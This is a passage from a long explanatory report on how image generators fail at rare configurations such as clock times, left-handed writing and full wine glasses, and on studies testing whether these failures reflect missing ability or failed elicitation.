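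| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Flux.2 Max | 27 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Krea 2 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An image generator can strongly default to one clock time and still draw others on request. Seedream 5 Pro drew 24 of 27 dials at 10:10 when the prompt left the time open, but it drew every requested time correctly when the prompt gave digits. Ideogram 4.5, by contrast, rarely drew 10:10 by default, but it never got all three clocks right from text alone.

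The errors also suggest that the tendency to draw 10:10 is only part of the problem. With digits, the 20 models drew 309 of 540 dials wrong or unreadably, and 136 of those (44 percent) showed 10:10. Most of the others had the hands in another wrong position, and in 26 cases the hour and minute hands were swapped. A model that draws 4:20 when the prompt says 6:50 has avoided 10:10 but still can't draw the requested time.

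Seedream 5 Pro got every digit test right, while Seedream 5 Lite, from the same family, got none right. A forecaster who tried only Lite could conclude that generators are stuck with the poses in their training photographs, while one who tried only Pro could conclude that the problem is over.

### What the reference dial reveals

Nine of the eleven models that failed completely with digits accept a reference picture. When given one, eight of the nine produced at least one fully correct picture, and MAI Image 2.5 and Seedream 5 Lite got all nine of their pictures right. These eight models can evidently draw clock hands at unusual angles, so their failure with digits is poor evidence of a limit on what they can draw.

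The diagram contains the answer as well as rephrasing the request, so this result doesn't establish an elicitation failure. With the diagram, a model can copy the angles of the hands instead of working them out from the digits 6:50. Some models also copied the diagram's flat look, which may have made the dials easier to draw or to read. Cazzaniga therefore treats the 37 points as the combined effect of everything the diagram supplied. So the models may lack the ability to convert a written time into a pair of angles.

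Some pictures from a pilot run point to the same step. In that run, Cazzaniga tried an earlier prompt, which gave the time in digits, on all 52 models. In six of the 152 pictures, the requested time appeared on the dial as text while the hands stayed at 10:10. Seedream 4 4K, for example, made three clocks with 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20 printed in their date windows and the hands at 10:10. Six pictures are too few to show that this is the usual cause of failure, but in those six the model had not simply overlooked the time, since it printed it on the dial.

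The study's nine pictures per model and request are enough to separate a model that always succeeds from one that never does, but not to rank the models in between. All three target times are far from 10:10, so the results can't show whether a nearby time like 10:20 would be easier to draw than 6:50. Cazzaniga also could not see whether the platforms rewrote prompts before passing them to a model.

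The readers may also have made errors. Earlier studies found that AI models often misread clocks, which is one reason Cazzaniga had the readers report hand positions. Two readers can still make the same mistake, and no person had yet checked a random sample of the dials they agreed on.

The study's most important limit for the forecasting argument is that it does not test where the bias comes from. Cazzaniga did not examine any training data, so the link to advertising photographs remains a hypothesis. Collections of billions of pictures probably include clocks showing 2:35, though these are less common. The study therefore measures very well how often generators fail, but it does not show how far beyond their training data they would have had to go to succeed.

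### Left-handed writing

There is much less evidence on left-handed writing. It became a public example in February 2025, when India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, raised it at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He said that an app asked to draw someone writing with their left hand "will most likely draw someone writing with their right hand", and he attributed this to the training data.

Journalists immediately tested whether image generators could draw a left-handed person writing. PetaPixel's *Indian Prime Minister Says AI Can’t Generate Images of Left-Handed People Writing* reports that DALL-E, then ChatGPT's image generator, drew a right-handed writer when explicitly asked for a left-handed one. Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew a right hand sketching with a distorted pen. Grok, X's chatbot, returned four pictures, all of right-handed writers. *AI Can Reimagine the World—Just Not for Left-Handed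 People*, from the Indian outlet BOOM, reports the same failure for Meta AI and ChatGPT but doesn't say how many pictures were requested.

PetaPixel's test consists of six pictures from three generators. A generator that drew the left hand correctly half the time would still produce four right-handed pictures in a row about 6 percent of the time, and a single right-handed picture half the time. The test supports Modi's "most likely", but not the stronger claim in PetaPixel's headline that AI can't generate such pictures.

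Both articles attribute the failure to the rarity of left-handed people, who make up roughly 10 percent of the population. PetaPixel also searched Google Images and the stock-photo site Shutterstock for people writing and found no left-handed writers. If photographs matched the population, though, a million pictures of people writing would include 100,000 left-handed writers, which ought to be plenty to learn from.

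Himanshu Pandey, a researcher BOOM interviewed, offered what seems a better explanation. Captions often leave out which hand a person is using, just as they often leave out how full a glass is. A model could therefore train on many pictures of left-handed writers without learning to connect them with the words "left hand". The phrase is also hard to interpret because the left hand of a person facing the camera is on the right side of the picture.

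*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, the November 2026 paper that describes an automated search for biases, examined handedness more carefully. However, its prompts described activities without naming a hand, so they tested which hand a model draws by default. In one pattern that held up in a repeat test, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Image drew right-handed people more often in sports, such as pitching a baseball, than in everyday tasks, such as writing notes or peeling fruit.

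This finding covers only what generators draw by default, and the clock results show that a generator with a strong default can still follow an explicit request for something else. Nobody appears to have published a 2026 test of whether current generators can draw a left-handed writer when explicitly asked, let alone one with success rates for many models.

### Full and empty containers

The most famous failure is the full wine glass, but there seem to be no published success rates for it on current models. O'Connor's video and the reports that followed it describe a few conversations and pictures. ChatGPT failed repeatedly in early 2025 and a later version succeeded at least once, but these examples don't establish how often either version succeeded.

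The closest measurements come from Object State Bench, Chen and colleagues' set of 200 prompts for common objects that are empty or have something missing. A program generated half of the prompts, and people wrote the other half about objects around them. GPT-4o-mini then classified each picture as matching its prompt or not.

Before any fine-tuning, the five open generators in the test did badly. Stable Diffusion 1.5 got 38 percent right, SDXL 33 percent, Stable Diffusion 2.1 31 percent, OmniGen 20 percent and FLUX.1 Dev 19 percent. On 214 prompts chosen from GenAI-Bench, an existing test, all five scored between 11 and 16 percent.

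These figures are less reliable than the clock results because an empty shelf has nothing that can be measured like the angle of a clock hand. On the GenAI-Bench prompts, a second automatic scoring method gave the same five generators between 39 and 47 percent. Many of the prompts also use negation, as in "a table without a bottle". Text encoders such as CLIP are known to handle negation poorly, so a model might be able to draw a bare table and still fail because the prompt contains the word "bottle". All five generators date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates don't describe current models.

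The results indicate that the models had trouble drawing a full wine glass because full is an unusual state for a wine glass. They draw kitchen shelves full by default and struggle to draw them empty, whereas they drew wine glasses half full by default and struggled to draw them full. A forecaster can't conclude from the wine glass that a generator lacks the concept of "full", since the same generator may fill every shelf it draws.

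### A search that did not start from famous failures

The failures with clocks, left hands and wine glasses attracted attention because someone noticed them. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Bohacek, Fel and colleagues instead searched for blind spots systematically.

They took 10,000 captioned pictures from LAION-5B and gave the captions to four older generators: Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. All four had been trained on LAION-5B or on collections derived from it. Each generator made one picture per caption, and they compared these with the real pictures to see which things appeared more or less often.

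Bohacek and colleagues used two networks to answer this without a list of things to look for. DINOv2 turned each picture into lists of numbers. A sparse autoencoder then rewrote each list as a combination of a few entries from a dictionary of 32,000, which it had learned from about 1.3 million photographs. Many entries correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a palm tree or the texture of wood, and the researchers treat each entry as a concept.

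For each concept, they compared its average strength in the generated pictures, g, with its average strength in the real ones, r. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the score is

δ = 1 / (1 + e^(r − g)).

A score of 0.5 means the concept is equally strong in both sets. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed if its score is below 0.1 and exaggerated if above 0.9. Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white areas of documents. Exaggerated concepts included wooden backgrounds, palm trees and dark shadows under animals.

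An exaggerated concept resembles a default, because the model keeps adding it where real pictures would not have it. A suppressed concept is close to a generation blind spot but is not necessarily one. If the caption never mentioned the white part of the document, for example, the model left out something nobody requested.

Bohacek and colleagues therefore tested two suppressed concepts by requesting them directly. ChatGPT wrote 50 prompts for each concept, and the generators made five pictures per prompt. Kandinsky generally failed to draw a bird feeder, though it sometimes drew parts of one, such as a string or a holder. Stable Diffusion 1.5 could draw bird feeders but generally failed to draw glossy DVDs, which Kandinsky could draw. These failures are much better supported than those in the press tests of left-handed writing, because each concept was tested with 250 pictures.

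The scores for all four generators spread further towards suppression than towards exaggeration, meaning the generators tended to leave things out more than they overdid them. The scores' skewness, which measures lopsidedness and is zero for a symmetrical distribution, ranged from −0.23 for Kandinsky to −0.54 for Stable Diffusion 2.1.

The comparison between generators bears on the measurement premise, the assumption that blind spots show how far a model gets beyond its data. If the training data determined the blind spots, models with similar data should have similar ones. The scores of the two Stable Diffusion versions matched closely, with a correlation of 0.82, but Stable Diffusion 1.5's correlation was 0.46 with Kandinsky and 0.41 with PixArt. A correlation of 0.41 means that either model's scores account for only about a sixth (0.41² ≈ 0.17) of the variation in the other's. Many blind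 spots thus seem to depend on how a model was built and trained as well as on its data.

Concepts that were rare in the real pictures still tended to have larger mismatches, especially among suppressed concepts. Bohacek and colleagues conclude that many blind spots come from the long tail of rare concepts. Their evidence is a correlation, and they measured frequency in a sample of 10,000 pictures, which they acknowledge may be too small to capture the rarest concepts.

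The generated pictures had about as many pairs of co-occurring concepts as the real ones, but a substantial share of the pairs were different, so the generators were evidently combining concepts in ways that the real pictures did not. This is weak evidence of composition, because unwanted pairings count as much as requested ones.

One of the paper's headings, "Generative Image Models Cannot Produce Unseen Concepts", goes further than the evidence. The comparison uses real pictures from a collection on which the generators trained, so the suppressed concepts are present in the training data. It shows that models can fail to reproduce what they learned from, but it doesn't test what they could do with a concept missing from that data.

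The method could also miss the best-known blind spots, because it can find only concepts that DINOv2 and the dictionary represent. A bird feeder is likely to have its own dictionary entry because it is an object, but the fill level of a glass or the angle of a clock hand may not have one. A generator could therefore draw every clock at 10:10 and still receive a normal score for clocks.

### How examples become famous

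People share failed pictures that are funny or surprising. Someone might make a video about a generator that can't draw a full wine glass, but few would write about one that correctly draws a teapot with two spouts. The public record therefore contains many failures and few of the rare configurations that models draw correctly.

A record of striking failures is weak evidence of how often models fail. Suppose one model fails on 50 of 1,000 rare configurations and another fails on 500. Ten striking examples could be collected from either, so a forecaster who sees only those examples can't tell which model fails ten times as often.

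Research papers select examples too. *WeGenBench* (2026), a collection of tests for image generators, illustrates the strength of learned habits with a tennis ball that GPT-Image-2 drew in the usual yellow-green when asked for a white one. In its other example, GPT-Image-2 and Seedream-4.5 were asked for five Mexican musicians, each holding a different instrument, and mixed up or dropped some of the instruments. These examples show that current models still fail in such ways, but they can't show how often.

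*FineGRAIN* (2025) covers a wider range of failures, sorting them into categories such as misspelled text or people in impossible poses, with prompts written for each. But because its prompts target these failures, they are not a fair sample of unusual requests.

Clocks were a selected example. Cazzaniga calls them "an extreme case", and journalists had written about them before the study began. The 34 percent success rate with digits is a sound figure for clocks, but it probably understates how well the same models handle rare configurations in general.

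Claims about failures also need retesting. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* distinguishes failure cases, which are single examples, from failure modes, which are patterns. In its experiments, AI agents proposed patterns in a model's behaviour, and a second round of about 100 fresh attempts tested each one. For handedness, a method that spread its pictures evenly over a fixed list of categories proposed an average of 5.75 patterns per run, of which only 0.35 passed the second round. The paper's own method, which gathers statistical evidence before accepting a pattern, proposed an average of 13.30, of which 13.20 passed.

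In the paper's tests of mirror symmetry, one agent claimed that GPT-Image-2 succeeded less than 90 percent of the time when it had to complete half of a Chinese character by reflection. When the test was repeated, it succeeded 95 times out of 100. The claim that it had trouble with several characters stacked on top of one another held up, with 70 successes out of 100. Nobody could have told from one bad picture of each kind which claim would hold up.

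To find out how often a generator fails on rare configurations, researchers would have to choose the configurations before seeing any results, for example by sampling at random from pairings that are rare in training captions, and then report every result, including the successes. Anyone could list the rare pairings for generators trained on open collections such as LAION-5B, but only the companies that hold the training data could do so for the generators in ChatGPT or Gemini.

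## Interventions that make the failures disappear

When a generator draws the wrong time on a clock, it may be unable to draw the right time, or it may be able to but not in response to that prompt. To find out which, researchers can change one thing about the model or the request and test again. They have done this with clocks, pizza slices, empty shelves, wine glasses and hairy octopuses, and most of the failures became much rarer. The conclusions we can draw about the original failure depend on what the researchers added.

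### Missing ability or elicitation failure

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) distinguish fine-tuning that elicits a capability the model already had from fine-tuning that teaches one it lacked. You may not be able to tell which happened from the model's scores before fine-tuning, because it can score zero whether the capability is hidden or absent. The difference matters for safety because people with little data and computing power may be able to elicit a hidden capability, while teaching a new one takes more information.

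Donoway and colleagues propose a way to measure that information. Just before the model trains on example i, they record its loss ℓᵢ, which is the number of bits needed to encode the right answer using the model's predictions. They then subtract L, the finished model's average loss on new examples, and add up the differences:

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L).

Suppose the loss starts two bits above its final level. If it stays there for five examples and then drops to the final level, the total is 10 bits. If it falls steadily over 1,000 examples, the total is about 1,000 bits. If the model needed only a slight adjustment, the total should be small. None of the studies of image generators below reports this measure, so they offer rougher evidence, such as the number of examples needed.

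The type of training also does not show whether a model gained a new ability or already had it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that fine-tuning on good examples can give a model behaviours it would not have produced on its own. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better outputs, may only make existing behaviours more common.

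The interventions can be sorted by what they add:

| What the researchers add | What a success suggests about the original failure |
|---|---|
| Information in the request, such as a drawn reference dial | The model can draw the thing but may be unable to work it out from words |
| A stronger internal signal, with no training | The model already had most of the ability |
| New training examples | The model lacked the ability, or lacked practice in connecting it to the words |
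| A new input channel, with training to use it | Words were a poor way to specify the request, though the training may also have taught the ability |

### A hidden ability in small models

The clearest evidence of an elicitation failure comes from small models whose training researchers could follow step by step. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained diffusion models on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, with 2,048 pictures of each. They then requested small blue circles, which the training data did not contain, from versions of the model saved at different points in training. They made the request in three ways:

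- **Ordinary request.** The model received the size and colour in the same form as in training.
- **Overprompting.** The request exaggerated the colour, for example by raising the amount of blue from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowering red and green from 0.4 to 0.3.
- **Internal manipulation.** The researchers added the component that stands for "blue" to the model's internal representation of the request.

Before about 6,000 training steps, ordinary requests, overprompting and internal manipulation all failed to produce small blue circles. From then on, overprompting and internal manipulation produced them in all five training runs. Ordinary requests started to work at about 8,000 steps in some runs and never worked in the others.

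If extra blue could produce the right picture by itself, it should have worked from the start. It worked only after a certain point, so the model had probably learned something by then that ordinary requests did not bring out. In another test, the researchers put the part of the finished model that processes requests into earlier versions of the same model. These also succeeded from around 6,000 training steps onward. After that point, the model seems mainly to have been learning to connect the request to an ability it already had.

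The same wrong picture could therefore result from a missing ability at 5,000 steps and from an elicitation failure at 7,000, and someone who saw only the picture could not tell which.

Ordinary requests can keep failing even after much more training. Park and colleagues also trained a model on photographs of faces that included no women with hats. When asked for a woman with a hat, the model still failed after two million steps, and its images mostly resembled women without hats. When the researchers manipulated the model's internals instead, the success rate rose at around 500,000 steps.

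Another experiment supports the suspicion that incomplete captions cause blind spots. The researchers removed the word "red" from some of the descriptions of red triangles, then asked the model for a blue triangle, which was not in the training data. As they removed the word more often, the triangle changed from blue to purple and finally to red. When half the descriptions lacked the word, ordinary requests still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps, while overprompting reached 100 percent accuracy after about 1,000. Captions that don't mention how full a wine glass is could hide an ability in the same way.

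Park and colleagues hypothesize that generative models in general have hidden capabilities of this kind. Their evidence comes mostly from simple shapes with two or three attributes.

### Methods that train nothing

Outsiders can't observe the training of most released image generators, but they can change how a trained model uses a prompt. If the model then correctly draws something it used to get wrong, without any new training, it probably already had much of the ability.

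An early intervention targeted the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. In *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models*, Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023) had Stable Diffusion draw 1,000 kinds of object, 100 times each. For the rarest quarter of these kinds, which included pay phones and oxygen masks, an automatic classifier recognised the object in only about half of the pictures. Many of these rare objects had appeared thousands of times in the training data.

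Samuel and colleagues suspected that during training the model had drawn common things from many noise patterns but rare things from only a few. Without changing the model's weights, they adjusted the starting noise until the picture resembled a few reference photographs. Human raters compared the resulting images of rare objects with those from a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion. They preferred the images made from adjusted noise 69 percent of the time, the fine-tuned model's images 16 percent, and neither 15 percent.

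This is only partial evidence of a hidden ability, because the photographs show what the object looks like. But they could not replace training altogether, since the generated pictures remained poor when the training data contained only a few examples of an object.

Newer methods don't need photographs of the rare thing. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models*, build on a standard technique called guidance. At each step, a diffusion model predicts the noise in the picture twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and the program exaggerates the difference. Jiang and colleagues add a third prediction, for an ordinary version of the same thing. For a hairy octopus, the calculation is

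prediction = ε(no prompt) + s × [ε("a hairy octopus") − ε(no prompt)] + r × [ε("a hairy octopus") − ε("an octopus")],

where ε is the predicted noise and s and r set the strength of each correction. The last bracket roughly isolates "hairy", so a larger r makes the octopus hairier. If r is too large, the octopus loses its shape. To prevent this, the method also generates a picture of an ordinary octopus and uses its outline as a guide. Unlike a reference dial, the outline does not contain the unusual part of the answer.

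They tested the method on RareBench, a collection of prompts for things with unusual attributes, such as a smiling rose. It has eight categories of 40 prompts each, and a language model scored the pictures. The method raised Stable Diffusion 3.5's average score across the categories from 79 to 88. Scores rose most for unusual actions, from 76.5 to 91.0, followed by unusual properties, from 80.0 to 93.0. Scores for relations between objects rose only from 74.0 to 76.5, so exaggerating an attribute seems to do little to improve how a scene is arranged.

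Scores also improved when the researchers replaced the ordinary version of the object with an unrelated object, such as a car instead of a frog, or with an empty prompt, though the ordinary version worked best. Part of the gain may therefore come from strengthening the prompt's effect, much as overprompting does in the small models, rather than from isolating the attribute.

*Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim that the ability already exists. The paper reports that a generator could draw a child riding a swing but had trouble drawing a carrot riding one, so it had evidently learned something about riding a swing. The paper's method changes only the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. It finds the main directions in which the words differ from one another and stretches those differences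 by a factor of 1.3. It then turns part of what remains towards the overall meaning of the prompt.

For unusual properties, this raised the RareBench score of Stable Diffusion 3.0 from 49.4 to 89.8 when GPT-4o was the judge, and from 33.3 to 85.2 with human judges. The model received no new examples, reference pictures or help from another model, so it could probably already draw many of these properties. The evidence is weaker for relations between objects, where GPT-4o's score rose only from 51.2 to 60.5. The researchers compared stretching factors on RareBench itself, so the gains may be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

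The size of these gains is not a reliable measure of how much ability was hidden, because it varies between studies. On unusual properties, unmodified Stable Diffusion 3.0 scores 49.4 in Kang and colleagues' tests and 70.0 in Jiang and colleagues'. An older method called R2F guides the picture with a common concept, such as a bearded person when the prompt asks for a bearded apple. It raises the model's score by 40 points in one study and 8 in the other.

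### New examples of empty shelves and full glasses

Fine-tuning can also reduce blind spots, but the source of the examples matters. Chen and colleagues created their 7,600 pairs of pictures and captions by having Stable Diffusion 1.5 draw several pictures for each prompt about something empty, then using GPT-4o-mini to discard those that did not match the prompt.

Fine-tuning on these pairs improved all five generators on Object State Bench, the researchers' test of empty things and missing objects:

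| Generator | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 38% | 54% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 31% | 54% |
| SDXL | 33% | 56% |
| FLUX.1 Dev | 19% | 56% |
| OmniGen | 20% | 44% |

The average gain was 24.6 percentage points. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, this looks largely like elicitation, because the model had drawn the fine-tuning pictures itself. It could already draw empty things some of the time, and fine-tuning made it do so more often.

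Much of the gain came from rewriting the captions. Before training, a language model reworded many of the simple ones, for example changing "an empty table" to "a table without any bottles on it". Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached 54 percent with this step and only 42 percent without it. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the model on about 12,000 real pictures from existing collections, its score fell slightly, to 35 or 36 percent. They attribute this to the small number of real pictures that clearly show an empty object.

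The models did not learn to control fullness in general. On separate GenAI-Bench prompts, the average gain was only 8.2 points. For 100 kinds of object absent from the fine-tuning data, the success rate of Stable Diffusion 1.5 rose from 13 to 20 percent. On prompts for full things, such as a tumbler full of water, it barely changed, going from 40 to 39 percent. GPT-4o-mini selected the training pictures and graded the results, so the models may partly have learned to produce pictures that GPT-4o-mini grades highly. However, a second automatic score also rose, by an average of 17.2 points on Object State Bench.

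In July 2025, Rapidata, a company that sells human feedback, used people's preferences instead of collected photographs to train Stable Diffusion on full wine glasses. The model generated pairs of pictures for the prompt "completely full wine glass", and people chose the better picture in each pair. A training method called D3PO then made the model more likely to produce pictures like the preferred ones. After 100 rounds, the model had trained on 12,800 pairs with about 25,600 human judgements, which cost about $100.

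By the end, the model was drawing much fuller glasses. Rapidata gives no success rate, so the improvement is visible only in its sample pictures. Its numbers compare two fine-tuned models, one trained on human choices and the other on GPT-4o's. People preferred the first model's pictures, partly because the second increasingly drew glasses that ran past the edge of the picture.

This looks like elicitation because no one showed the model a full wine glass from outside, but the model may have gone beyond what it could draw at the start. If people keep choosing the fuller of two glasses, each round can shift the range of fill levels upwards, and after 100 rounds the model may draw a level it never reached before. To tell which happened, Rapidata would have had to generate thousands of glasses with the original model and check whether any were full.

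An attempt with another training method produced full glasses, but the liquid looked more like beer. This fits the idea that generating a full wine glass requires composition, since full glasses of beer are common in photographs.

### A new way to specify an angle

The largest improvement on clocks came from changing how the model receives the time. Güzelant and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1, an old generator that put both hands within 6° of the requested time in less than 1 percent of pictures. Six degrees is one minute on the minute hand. Their method has four steps:

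1. **Convert the time into angles.** At 6:50, the minute hand is at 300° and the hour hand at 205°, measured clockwise from 12.
2. **Encode each angle as its sine and cosine.** This gives 359° and 1° similar numbers, although 359 and 1 are far apart.
3. **Turn the numbers into tokens.** A token is a unit of text, such as a word, that the model represents as a list of numbers. A small network produces one artificial token for the hour hand and one for the minute hand, and these go into the prompt in place of words for the time.
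4. **Fine-tune the model to use the tokens.** The original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the small network and a light set of added weights. During most of the training, the program also restricts each token's influence to the area around its hand or around the whole clock.

In a second stage, the model learns not to swap the two hands. The training data consist of 10,406 synthetic clock pictures with exact hand angles.

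Three automatic clock readers then judged 960 pictures for each version of the model. The table gives the range across the readers.

| Version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Both hands within 6° |
|---|---|
| Original model, time in the prompt | 0.4–0.9% |
| Original model, hand positions described in words | 0.3–0.8% |
| Fine-tuned model, time in the prompt | 0.2–0.7% |
| Fine-tuned model, angle tokens | 63–78% |
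| Angle tokens without restricting where they act during training | 9–10% |
| Tokens made from plain numbers instead of sine and cosine | 0–0.9% |

People read a sample of 100 clocks from the full method and found 75 percent correct. The result varied with the random choices made in training, as it did for the small models that drew arrows, and averaged 72 percent over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 11 points.

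The third row is the most informative control because fine-tuning with the time in words did not help, so the new pictures alone can't explain the gain. The last two rows show that the tokens alone were not enough either. The model needed a suitable description of the angle and training that tied each token to its hand.

This does not prove that the original model could already draw any time, because the method adds training pictures as well as a new input, and the fine-tuned model may have learned to place the hands from those pictures. But the old generator needed only a small set of added weights to do so, which makes a basic inability to draw clock hands at unusual angles unlikely. The original failure seems to lie largely in turning the written time into hand positions.

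The clock result also doesn't show that the model can go beyond its training data. The training pictures cover 712 of the 720 minutes on a 12-hour clock, so nearly all the times tested had appeared in training.

The researchers used fractions of round objects, such as pizzas and pies, to test whether a model could draw values missing from its training data. They trained a separate model on 10,000 pictures with slices from 5° to 360° in steps of 5°. It drew the requested fraction to within 0.10 in 89.5 percent of pictures. Ordinary generators did so in about 20 percent, roughly the same as a model that always drew half a pizza. The trained model's accuracy was 88.8 percent for new kinds of object and 84.9 percent for fractions between those in the training data, so it had learned to interpolate. It did poorly on slices below 5°, the smallest in training.

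The new input also gave the model identical numbers for an empty plate and a whole pizza, because 0° and 360° have the same sine and cosine. When asked for a whole pizza, the model sometimes drew a narrow slice, although its training data included whole pizzas and ordinary generators draw them by default. Adding the fraction itself to the input fixed the whole pizzas in the examples shown, but made very small slices much too large. The failure on whole pizzas came from how the input encoded the angle, not from a lack of examples or an inability to draw them.

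## Repeated tests of the same prompts over the years

A forecaster who relies on a model's blind spot needs it to last. Researchers can test this stability premise by giving the same prompts to successive models and recording when the failures disappear.

### Davis's 17 prompts

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus have kept one of the few such records. In autumn 2022 they separately asked OpenAI's generator DALL-E 2 for familiar things with unusual parts, such as a rabbit with four ears or a violin without a bridge. *Don't Ride This Bike!* (Marcus and Davis, 2024) reports one partial success by DALL-E 2 among the 17 prompts they later repeated, a table with a glass top and wooden legs, which it got right in two of four pictures.

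Davis gave ChatGPT the 17 prompts in November 2024 and again in July 2025, and described the tests in two reports, both titled *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (Davis, 2024, 2025). ChatGPT had three attempts at each prompt, and Davis explained the problem after each wrong picture.

| Date | Image generator | Right | Wrong | Share of the 2022 failures remaining |
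|---|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 1 (partly) | 16 | |
| November 2024 | DALL-E 3, through ChatGPT | 5 | 12 | 75% (48–93%) |
| July 2025 | GPT-4o, through ChatGPT | 13 | 4 | 25% (7–52%) |

The number of failures in November 2024 is uncertain by one in either direction. Davis's notes on the individual prompts give 12, but Marcus and Davis count 13 and Davis's later report gives 11.

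The last column gives 95 percent confidence intervals, which are wide because there are so few prompts. They are also calculated as if the prompts were a random sample of failures, although Marcus and Davis chose them to expose weaknesses. The direction of change is much clearer than its size. Between the two reruns, eight prompts went from wrong to right and none went from right to wrong. If both directions had been equally likely, the chance of all eight changes being improvements would have been 1 in 256.

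About a quarter of the failures disappeared in the first 25 months, and two-thirds of the rest in the next eight. At the earlier pace, only about one of the remaining 12 would have disappeared by July 2025, so a forecast extrapolated from the record in November 2024 would have been badly wrong. In December 2024, Marcus and Davis wrote that relating language to pictures reliably might take "altogether new approaches to learning language".

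The most likely reason for the jump is that OpenAI replaced the image generator. Davis used ChatGPT-4o both times, but in 2024 it sent image requests to DALL-E 3, and by July 2025 it used the generator that OpenAI had released that March.

The four remaining failures were an aeroplane with eagle's wings in place of its own, a coffee cup with many holes, a bicycle with orange pedals and a bicycle without wheels. The two bicycle failures are debatable. ChatGPT kept drawing wheels on the wheelless bicycle in 2024, but in 2025 Davis's last complaint was about the chain, so the wheels had apparently gone. The objection to the bicycle with orange pedals was that only one pedal was visible. A stricter reading of the original prompts might leave two failures out of 16.

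There seems to be no 2026 rerun. Davis, in *Reports on Informal Experiments*, listed none as of May 2026.

### The repair of the full wine glass

O'Connor's video made the full wine glass famous in February 2025, and OpenAI released the new generator in late March. The journalist Ben Patterson tried it straight away and found, in *I Asked ChatGPT for a Full Glass of Wine*, that it could draw the glass "with considerable reliability", while Google's Imagen 3, Grok 3, Microsoft's Copilot and a version of Flux all failed. On OpenAI's user forum, a participant in the thread *Why Can’t ChatGPT* proposed closing it because the new model had resolved the problem.

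Patterson suggested that the model might have inferred what a full wine glass looks like without examples, or that someone at OpenAI might have given it many pictures of full glasses. A third possible explanation is the new design. DALL-E 3 was a separate program that received its instructions from ChatGPT, whereas GPT-4o can produce pictures itself, so what it has learned about fullness from text may influence them more directly.

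Willison points out in *Introducing 4o Image Generation* that OpenAI had already shown pictures made by GPT-4o in May 2024, so the company did not design the system in response to the video. It could still have added pictures of full glasses to the training data in the last few weeks before release. The hobbyist who fine-tuned FLUX needed only a handful of poor photographs.

The new generator also improved in other ways, so there is less need to explain the wine result by a special fix. *An Empirical Study of GPT-4o Image Generation Capabilities* (2025) compared it with Gemini 2.0 Flash and Midjourney v6.1 on a few prompts and found it better at attaching attributes to the right objects, counting, and relations between objects. It still struggled with unusual shapes, such as an oval sphere between a rectangular prism and a pentagonal pyramid. Davis's rerun also makes a special fix less necessary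 as an explanation, since it seems unlikely that OpenAI collected pictures of rabbits with four ears and violins without bridges. However, the new generator failed when Patterson asked for clocks set to particular times.

Several kinds of evidence could separate the explanations:

- **Nearby requests.** If OpenAI trained the model on full wine glasses, it should do much better on those than on a wine glass filled to 80 percent or a measuring cup filled with flour. Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned model, which improved on empty things but not on full ones, shows what such a narrow repair looks like.
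- **Earlier versions.** A copy of GPT-4o saved before February 2025 would show whether the ability was there before the video.
- **Controlled training.** Training the old and new designs on the same pictures would isolate the effect of the design, as Farid and colleagues did with small models.
- **The data.** A count of full wine glasses in the training data for both generators would show whether OpenAI had added any.

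Outsiders can do only the first of these. On present evidence, a general improvement best explains most of what changed in March 2025, though OpenAI may also have fixed the glass separately. The better design and the better generalisation may be the same thing.

### Alexander's bet

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that image generators would learn to follow complicated prompts within three years. Alexander expected slightly better language models to solve most of the problem. Vitor thought the generators' failures showed that they lacked an internal model of the world.

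In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander describes a bet on five image prompts, including an oil painting in which a man in a factory looks at a cat in a top hat, and a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick. The best generator available on June 1, 2025 would make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. The pseudonymous writer Gwern would settle disputes.

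| Date | Generator | Prompts right | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | Graders at the data company Surge |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Graders at Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement |

The scores depended on who judged the images. Alexander claimed victory in September 2022 after counting three successes, but Surge's graders later found one. The LessWrong forum post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* reported four successes for Imagen 3, from only four pictures per prompt.

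These were easy terms for Alexander. If a generator gets each prompt right in only one picture out of ten, it has a 65 percent chance of at least one success in ten tries for each prompt, which gives him a 77 percent chance of winning. But GPT-4o did far better than required, getting every prompt right on the first try.

Vitor conceded. In *Open Thread 390*, Alexander also accepted Vitor's complaint that Alexander had slightly changed the terms and twice announced victory without consulting him.

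### Marcus's reply

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that this showed generators had mastered composition. The five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and a company could have hired people to make examples of exactly those scenes. This problem is called contamination, and a contaminated prompt tests whether the model has learned that scene rather than the general skill.

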